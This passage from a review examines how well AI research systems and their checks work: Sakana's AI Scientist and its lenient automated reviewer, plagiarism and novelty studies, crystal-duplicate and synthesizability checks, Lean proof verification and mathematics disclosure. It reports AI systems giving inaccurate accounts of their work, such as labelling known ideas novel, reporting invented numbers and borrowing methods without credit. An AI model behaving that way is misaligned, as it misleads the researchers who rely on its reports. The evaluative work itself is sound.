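*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) also describes a successor that needs no template. The successor starts from a broad topic, searches the literature while drafting its ideas, and writes its own code. It tries many versions of each experiment in parallel, in four stages: getting a basic version working, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best version to continue from.

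### How often the reviewer agrees with people

The automated reviewer reads the text of a paper, writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision. To test it, the developers compared its decisions on 500 papers with the ones that ICLR, another leading conference, made in 2022. For the *Nature* paper, they tested a newer reviewer on papers that included some from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training. The human baseline comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS had two groups of people judge the same papers.

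A reviewer's balanced accuracy is the average of how often it accepts papers the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers the conference rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| Reviewer | Rejects accepted papers | Accepts rejected papers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (NeurIPS 2021) | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| 2024 reviewer (ICLR 2022) | 39% | 31% | 65% |
| 2026 reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 17% | 52% | 66% |

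The newest reviewer matches people on balanced accuracy, but its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting papers are the reverse of theirs. It accepts more than half of the papers that the conference rejected. That is the worse error for a program that screens large numbers of machine-written papers, most of them presumably weak. If 10% of the papers deserved acceptance, 24% of those that people accepted would be good, compared with 18% for the 2024 reviewer and 15% for the newest one. The comparison is rough because the three rows come from different sets of papers.

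Lu and colleagues argue that the AI Scientist's papers get better with each generation of language models, because this reviewer's scores rise steadily with the model's release date. But a newer model might earn a higher score by writing more convincingly, and a reviewer this lenient would be poor at telling that apart from better research. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) also depends on AI reviewers, using several to compare papers from four research systems, including both of Sakana's.

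### Twelve ideas, all labeled novel

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first version of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to save energy in recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and gave it a simple program that learns from film ratings. They also had to provide two starting ideas, and chose ones that researchers had already published. The AI Scientist added ten ideas of its own and labeled all twelve novel.

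One of the system's ten ideas was micro-batching, a well-known technique in which a model learns from a few examples at a time. One of the two starting ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a way of testing a model on fewer splits of the data. Semantic Scholar includes papers that use that exact name, so gaps in the database cannot explain why the system judged the idea novel. The check did sometimes work, since in earlier trials the system had occasionally labeled an idea as not novel.

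Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. Some of the others ran but tested the wrong thing. The e-fold experiment was supposed to compare two, three, four and five splits, but the program used two every time. It also never reran the standard method for comparison, but the paper reported that e-fold did better. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one section consisted of the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

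The automated reviewer rejected all seven papers, but mostly for milder faults, such as relying on one small dataset. It missed the flawed results and the missing sections. Beel and colleagues then gave it ten human-written papers, half of which a conference had accepted, and it rejected nine. They write that the nine included four of the accepted papers, but also that the only paper it accepted was one that people had rejected. If the second statement is right, it rejected all five accepted papers.

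In the developers' own 2024 test, GPT-4o's raw verdicts rejected 67–76% of accepted papers. The 39% in the table came from replacing those verdicts with a cutoff on the numerical score. Beel and colleagues seem to have used the raw verdicts, which would make the severity they found less surprising.

Their evaluation covers one field, one template and a language model from May 2024, so the 42% figure is weak evidence about the successor. They were also impressed by how little each paper required, about $6 and three and a half hours of human work, and they thought a hurried instructor might give one a passing grade as a student's assignment.

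### Old methods under new names

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for borrowing that is harder to spot than the wrong label on micro-batching. They asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Ten were papers that Sakana had presented as examples of the AI Scientist's work. The other 40 were proposals from a system by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which also checks its ideas against Semantic Scholar. Four of the proposals were published examples, and the other 36 were newly generated.

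The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to something in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm. By this standard, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were plagiarized, or 18 (36%) including cases where they could not reach those authors.

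Three of the AI Scientist's ten papers were among the confirmed cases. One of them, "DualDiff", uses learned weights to combine the outputs of two diffusion models, the type of network behind MatterGen. An earlier paper on Switch Diffusion Transformer has the same weighting mechanism and a very similar training penalty. The AI Scientist did not cite that paper, despite 20 rounds of searching for papers to cite. One of the other system's proposals used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix".

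Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which encourages false accusations. Their published counts imply that the authors who replied upheld 12 of 18 accusations and downgraded the other six. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it cannot show that AI systems borrow more than people do. But telling experts not to suspect plagiarism also biases their judgments. When Si and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals without suspecting plagiarism, the experts missed the source of the "resonance graph" and on the whole rated the AI's ideas as more novel than human ones. According to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a follow-up study found that the AI's ideas scored significantly lower than human ones once researchers carried them out.

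Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the sources in the confirmed cases, and OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, found one. The documents that scored 5 had already passed their own system's literature check. In Si and colleagues' system, that check removes only about 1% of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi tested where detection fails by having GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, then giving two language models different amounts of help in detecting them.

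| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 89% | 89% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51% | 69% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1% | 33% |

The models usually recognized a copy when given the original to compare, so the main difficulty is finding the original. Turnitin and OpenScholar caught none of the 36 disguised papers they received. However, every proposal in this test was a copy, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test did not measure how often these methods would wrongly flag an original paper.

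### The paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist's strongest result came from an ICLR 2025 workshop, where the developers submitted three papers by the successor system with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper, and the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

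People chose which papers to submit, though nobody edited them. At each stage the developers kept the most promising outputs, and they picked the final three for their fit with the workshop's theme, working code that matched the idea, and correct formatting. Lu and colleagues reply that the system would have written the same papers without this selection, only at a greater total cost. That is true of the best paper, but the selection means the test does not measure the quality of a typical one.

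The workshop also accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three papers has an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one gets in 97% of the time. One success in three is therefore compatible with papers somewhat below the workshop's average. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which the workshop had asked for. The developers judged that it met the workshop's standard but that none of the three met the main conference's.

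Sakana AI announced this as the first fully AI-generated paper "to pass a rigorous human peer-review process". The *Nature* paper more carefully specifies the first round of review for a workshop. The developers do not seem to have replied directly to either critical study, but in *Nature* they concede many of the same faults, including naive ideas, wrongly implemented methods and inaccurate citations. They also list the use of other people's ideas without credit as a risk of such systems. They expect better models to fix many of the coding problems, but are less sure about confident false statements.

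### Newer novelty checks

By 2026, some language models had become good at telling novel ideas from unoriginal ones, but the AI Scientist's search procedure made them worse at it. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. For each paper, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate an idea in the same field, in one attempt and without access to the literature, and they assumed that these ideas were not novel. A computer science professor who judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources agreed with their labels every time, including on 25 pairs that the best AI judge had gotten wrong.

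They then compared the AI Scientist's checker with a single prompt that defines novelty and asks for a verdict. The counts below are derived from their published scores, assuming 154 ideas of each kind.

| Check | Model | Novel ideas labeled novel | Generated ideas labeled novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's checker | Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 (90%) | 54 (35%) |
| Single prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 (83%) | 4 (3%) |
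| AI Scientist's checker | GPT-5.4 | 23 (15%) | 0 |
| Single prompt | GPT-5.4 | 74 (48%) | 1 (1%) |

With Claude Opus 4.6, the checker was too lenient, as it had been for Beel and colleagues. If one idea in ten were novel, only 22% of the ideas it passed would be novel, compared with 78% for the single prompt. With GPT-5.4, the same checker was so strict that it would have rejected most of the good ideas. Running the checker on the whole set with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $82, compared with $5 for the prompt.

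Searching can lead a model to overrate or underrate an idea's novelty. In one example, GPT-5.4 at first dismissed an idea for learning representations of taste and smell as a combination of known parts. After receiving five related papers, it called the idea novel because none contained the whole combination. In another, it matched each part of an idea to a different paper and so rejected the combination, which reviewers had praised. A stronger model with unlimited web searches did no better than several models with five papers each.

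Newer models were not consistently better. Scores on this test rose from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 but were lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.1. Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 which of two ideas was novel and told it that reviewers had found one of them novel. When they removed that information from the prompt, 56% of its verdicts changed and its accuracy was below 50%.

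A model can give sensible reasons for a poor judgment of novelty. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from conference submissions and found that models gave reasons much like the human reviewers' but often reached different scores. On the same benchmark, *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.4, tended to give scores in the middle of the scale, although a filter depends most on the low scores.

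AI judges may also favor machine-written ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from published papers. In 50 comparisons, two AI judges found GPT-5.5's question less obvious 82% and 52% of the time. Two human experts, who did not know which was which, leaned the other way, preferring the published paper's question 78% and 56% of the time. They found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. However, the experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, so their judgments are an imprecise standard.

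Across the full benchmark, both AI judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious in 27% of cases when they scored the questions separately, and in 49% when they scored them side by side. The AI co-scientist and Robin also rank their hypotheses by direct comparison, but they compare machine-written ideas only with one another.

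## Checks proposed since the disputes and what they catch

The AI Scientist's search for precedents made some language models worse at judging novelty, so adding a check does not always help. Researchers in materials science and mathematics have proposed narrower checks, each aimed at one kind of error. Some are programs that finish almost at once, while others take specialists days to carry out.

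### Measuring how close two crystals are

A novelty filter for crystals has to decide whether two structures are the same. The usual programs reduce each crystal to a standard repeating unit, then line the units up and report a match if they differ by less than set tolerances. Kurlin argues that both steps are unsound.

Repeating units are a problem because they can jump in size when atoms barely move. In a row of atoms spaced exactly 1 apart, the pattern repeats every 1. If every second atom moves by 0.01, the gaps alternate between 1.01 and 0.99, and the repeating unit doubles to 2.

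Kurlin's group compares distances between atoms instead. Its descriptor, the Pointwise Distance Distribution, lists the distances from each atom to its nearest neighbors in increasing order. In the original row, every atom has neighbors at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2. After the shift, the distances are 0.99, 1.01, 2 and 2. No entry changes by more than 0.01, so the descriptor shows that the rows are almost identical.

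Tolerances can also make counts inconsistent. With a tolerance of 0.02, crystal A can match B and B can match C, each at a difference of 0.015, while A and C differ by 0.03 and do not match. The number of "unique" crystals among the three then depends on which one the program processes first. A descriptor that gives a distance avoids this contradiction, but counting new crystals still requires a cutoff.

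In September 2021, the group privately reported five suspicious pairs to the curators of the Cambridge Structural Database. In one pair, the geometry matched almost to the last decimal place, although one crystal supposedly contained samarium and the other europium. Such a match between different elements is suspicious, as with the exact duplicates in GNoME's list, and here it suggests that someone copied the data. Five journals opened investigations, but only two papers have been retracted. The curators updated their comments on the five pairs in February 2026. According to Kurlin, thousands more entries await investigation.

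The curators objected that near-duplicates can be legitimate, as when one substance is measured repeatedly. Kurlin answers that real measurements always differ a little, so only near-perfect agreement is suspicious. But even near-perfect agreement can have an openly stated explanation. One of the five pairs comes from a 1976 paper, which stated that the atomic positions in a palladium compound and its platinum version were not significantly different. The descriptor can find such a pair, but a person has to find out why the numbers agree.

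A close match to a known structure weakens the claim that a predicted crystal is structurally new, even if nobody copied anything. Leslie Schoop, one of the A-Lab's critics, has started using this kind of structural distance to support claims of new structure types. The method misses any precedent not in the database, and it cannot show that a predicted crystal would form.

### Cleaning the test sets

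Duplicates also distort the tests that developers use to compare crystal generators. In *All that structure matches does not glitter*, Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues (2025) examined carbon-24, a standard set of 10,153 carbon crystals. For every pair, they tightened the tolerances of the usual matching program until the two structures no longer matched. Many pairs still matched at extremely tight settings, so they were almost certainly the same crystal described with different repeating units. Keeping one crystal from each group of duplicates left 4,250, or 42% of the set.

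Each distinct crystal therefore appeared 2.4 times on average. If a random 60% of a dataset goes into training, a test crystal with one duplicate has a 60% chance of having that duplicate in the training set, and a test crystal with two duplicates has an 84% chance of having at least one there. A generator could then score well by reproducing crystals from its training set.

Developers usually treat two units as matching even if their edges differ by up to 30% and their angles by up to 10 degrees, so a badly distorted prediction can count as correct. Martirossyan and colleagues used tolerances of 0.2% and 0.4 degrees to find duplicates. They acknowledge that their method identifies likely duplicates and that any definition of a match is somewhat arbitrary.

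Researchers released cleaned versions of carbon-24. For two other datasets, they proposed new splits that keep all crystals of the same composition together, so that a generator cannot be trained on one form of a compound and tested on another. These changes make comparisons between generators fairer, but they do not check individual predictions. A dataset without duplicates can also still list a disordered crystal as ordered.

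### Comparing generators with ordinary substitution

A generator's success rate means little unless it is compared with a simpler method's. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025), Szymanski, the lead author of the A-Lab paper, and Bartel compared four generative models, including MatterGen, with two older methods. *Random enumeration* puts random elements into one of 1,783 known structure types and keeps the formulas whose charges can balance. *Ion exchange* starts from a stable known compound and swaps ions that often replace each other in real crystals, for example turning CaTiO₃ into SrTiO₃.

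They collected 500 crystals per method, all absent from the Materials Project, and computed their energies with DFT. A crystal counted as stable only if it was on or below the hull, a much stricter test than the 100 meV allowance used for MatterGen's 39% score. The last column below combines the first two.

| Method | Candidates that are new to the database | New candidates that are stable | New and stable, per 1,000 candidates |
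|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 67 |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 28 |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 24 |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 17 |
| Random enumeration | 98.6% | 1.4% | 14 |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 8 |

Ion exchange performs best by a wide margin, but it can only produce new compositions in known structures, many of them close relatives of known compounds, which is what chemists disliked about GNoME's list. Only the generative models proposed structure types missing from a standard catalog, and none of those crystals were stable. The percentages imply there were 91 such crystals. If each had been as likely to be stable as the rest of its model's output, there would still have been about a 12% chance that none were, so this is only weak evidence that the models cannot find a stable new structure type.

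The generative models did better at some targeted searches. When the goal was a band gap (an electronic property) near 3 electronvolts, 61% of FTCP's new crystals came within 0.5 electronvolts of it, compared with 37% for ion exchange. However, only 3% of FTCP's crystals in that search were stable, compared with 15% for ion exchange.

Szymanski and Bartel also tested a fast filter, a neural network called CHGNet that estimates a crystal's energy within seconds. Discarding everything CHGNet predicted to be unstable raised the stable share from 9.2% to 15.2% for ion exchange and from 2.0% to 22.4% for FTCP. The filter helped MatterGen and CDVAE much less. CHGNet's average error was 47 meV per atom on crystals from ion exchange but about 155 meV on crystals from those two models, probably because those crystals are less similar to its training data. The filter is therefore least reliable for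 the most unusual candidates.

### Predicting whether a compound can be made

Several groups have trained models to predict synthesizability. The main difficulty is that chemists publish their successes but rarely their failures. Developers therefore train the models on compounds that chemists have made, treat the rest as unlabeled, and assume that a compound very unlike the known ones is probably hard to make. They report that their models classify 80–90% of known compounds as synthesizable, but a model that accepted every compound would score 100% on this measure.

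Schlesinger and colleagues tested four of these models for false positives on 2,673 computer-generated oxides. Nobody had tried to make the oxides, so the team compared the predictions with two energy limits. One was 100 meV per atom above the hull. The other was a score of 100 meV per atom for the best available recipe. This score combines the energy released in forming the target with how strongly by-products compete. Of 2,495 published reactions, 92% scored below the limit, so the team treated recipes with higher scores as unlikely to work.

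| Test | Accepted, of all 2,673 | Accepted, of the 679 more than 200 meV above the hull |
|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | 77% | 56% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% | 66% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% | 39% |
| SynthNN | 14% | Close to none |
| Both energy limits | 16% | None |

Three of the four models accepted many crystals that would be exceptional if anyone made them. SynthNN accepted a share close to the 16% that passed the energy limits, but often not the same crystals. It accepted only 40% of those within both limits. SynthNN may have learned more because it was trained to distinguish known compounds from random formulas, which are less realistic than the hypothetical crystals in databases.

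The energy limits can also be wrong. The calculations cover only recipes with two solid ingredients, and they leave out how fast atoms move and the entropy of mixed sites. A compound that would form only in a disordered state could pass both limits, so the disorder classifier applied to GNoME would be a useful complement. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that current synthesizability models are probably no more useful than energy calculations, and that only attempts at synthesis can validate them.

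Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI has to be combined with chemical insight. They consider language and image models a poor precedent for materials science because its data are scarce and synthesis is complicated. The baseline results partly support them. More training data raised MatterGen's share of stable crystals from 3.0% to 5.4%, but ion exchange, which has knowledge about interchangeable ions built in, reached 9.2%. Records of failed syntheses might help more than further computed crystals, but few exist.

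### Comparing a Lean proof with a trusted statement

Comparator, the Lean tool described earlier, gives mathematicians a stricter check for formal proofs. It compares a proof with a trusted "challenge" file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. This catches proofs that add an assumption or change a definition.

Comparator relies completely on the challenge file. Aristotle's proof of Erdős Problem 124 would have passed, because the statement left out the same condition that the website did. The check is also weaker if the company that generated the proof writes the challenge, since one misunderstanding can then affect both files. It is safer for an outside specialist to write the challenge, ideally before seeing the proof.

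For a theorem like Yang–Mills existence, writing the right statement is the hard part. Douglas and four colleagues, all specialists, wrote stronger tests for OpenAI's theorem and reported on them about a month after the announcement.

### Libraries that specialists have reviewed

A challenge is much easier to read if its definitions come from a library that specialists already trust. OpenAI's nine-line statement about the Riemann zeta function, which uses Mathlib's definition, is therefore much easier to check than Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups.

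Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, want a comprehensive library of this quality, which both people and AI systems could use to check their reasoning as they work. They are sympathetic to formalizing all of mathematics with AI but object to doing it as fast as possible. They argue mainly that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is useful only if others can build on it. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written code for a result on sphere packing that a group of mathematicians was already formalizing. The group found that cleaning up the code took more effort than starting again, so it discarded the code and wrote its own, with help from AI.

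They make an exception for results whose truth is in question. The ordinary-language version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was mostly incomprehensible, and people became convinced the proof was correct because of the Lean version. But they report that many of the formal and informal versions in OpenAI's October release "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

A reviewed library would make such mismatches easier to notice, but it would not show whether a theorem was new or who first had the idea behind it. Building the library would take a large coordinated effort, and Avigad et al. acknowledge that some of their close colleagues strongly oppose large-scale formalization with AI.

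### Prompts, costs and failures

No proof checker can show how many problems a company tried before it succeeded. On September 29, 2026, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked companies to publish this number. It later demanded the immediate release of the Yang–Mills proof. AGMAI's members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board. AGMAI says that its members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions.

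AGMAI's recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), draw on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. A week later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and said it had drawn on the group's advice. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and the analysis by Leech and colleagues show how far OpenAI followed the recommendations.

| Request | What OpenAI provided in October |
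|---|---|
| Name of the model | "Internal frontier model" in the announcement |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Both for ten proofs |
| Time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 tried |
| A formal proof where possible | Complete Lean certificates for 42% |
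| A repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository that OpenAI runs |
| Support for human understanding | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

The number of attempts is probably the most valuable item. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared the August results, which came without that number, to a lottery win. A €20,000 prize is less impressive if the winner spent €5,000 on tickets than if they spent €20. For the October results, Leech and colleagues estimate that computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total per result was about eleven times higher, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

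The three-hour average is also weak evidence about the zeta function result, perhaps the most important one. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure.

Some mathematicians reject the whole arrangement. The advisory group had first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring this "central premise". OpenAI did not follow the request, and said that testing its internal models on mathematics remains important. However, the advisory group wrote its other recommendations for companies that would continue such testing anyway, so OpenAI's partial compliance still has some value.

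Later in October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and described asking outside experts to organize groups to study them. This description of the manuscripts is more modest, but the approach leaves much of the checking to other people.

Disclosure exposes selective reporting but not mathematical errors. It would not have revealed the uncredited argument in the sphere-packing paper either, because a prompt does not show what a model learned in training. The advisory group therefore also asks companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently.

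### Unpublished questions and human referees

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research questions whose answers are not yet public, so a system cannot find the answers in the literature or remember them from training. This avoids the main problem with the Erdős announcements. The project has released three batches of ten questions.

In February 2026, the mathematicians posted a first batch of ten questions from their own research, along with encrypted answers. *First Proof* (2026) cautions that ten questions are too few for a benchmark. Anyone could try them for a week, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six. But some of the proposed solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much humans had helped. OpenAI attempted all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions*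 (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The organizers ran the systems themselves for the second batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the four they tested: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems that call publicly available models. Referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) describes the grades as ones a journal might use, from essentially flawless to rejected. Jiang and colleagues report that on seven of the ten questions, at least one system earned one of the top two grades. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven answers basically right.

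In the third batch, in October, each of five systems had 24 hours to answer all ten questions. Two or three referees scored each answer from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results.

| System | Correct answers, of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
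| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

The negative scores penalize systems for making people read wrong proofs. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege declined to answer five questions and got three of the other five right. None of the verifiers in the earlier cases penalized the generator for wasting a specialist's time.

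Ten questions still give only a rough measure. Nine correct answers are consistent with a true success rate of about 55% to nearly 100%, and seven with about 35% to 93%, so ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra may be luck. Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the second and third batches, because both the questions and the scoring changed. Contributors to the third batch needed a complete proof of at most twelve pages for each question, which excludes most famous open problems. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a system's next proof will be correct.

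*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the referees' reports to measure whether programs can find the errors that mathematicians found. It keeps only the answers on which the referees agreed. Grading that takes less work can miss such errors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* had a language model compare its own system's results with the published answers. As the paper notes, these grades are not reviews of the proofs, so a correct conclusion with a faulty argument could pass.

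### What checking costs

Harvard FAS reports that 30 mathematicians spent two days refereeing the second batch. That is 60 person-days for 39 answers, or about one and a half person-days per answer, not counting any preparation.

| Check | Who does it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizability model | A program | Almost none |
| Energy and recipe calculations | A program | Minutes per compound with a neural network, hours with DFT |
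| Synthesis | Chemists or robots | Days per compound |
| Formal statement of Yang–Mills existence | Five specialists | About a month |
| First Proof refereeing | At least two specialists per answer | A day and a half of work per answer |

At the First Proof rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 person-days to check, or five years of work for one mathematician. The true figure is probably much higher, since some papers are far longer than a First Proof answer and few people can judge each one. The model used about 1,100 hours of computing for its 372 results, and a company can run many such jobs at once.

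The gap is wider for crystals. The A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, a single laboratory would need more than 300 years to try to make the 381,000 crystals GNoME predicted to be stable, not counting the time needed to check the X-ray analysis.

Filters that are easy to apply can reduce the lab work. The two energy limits reduced Schlesinger and colleagues' 2,673 oxides to 427, which would shorten the work from more than two years to about four months at the A-Lab's original pace.
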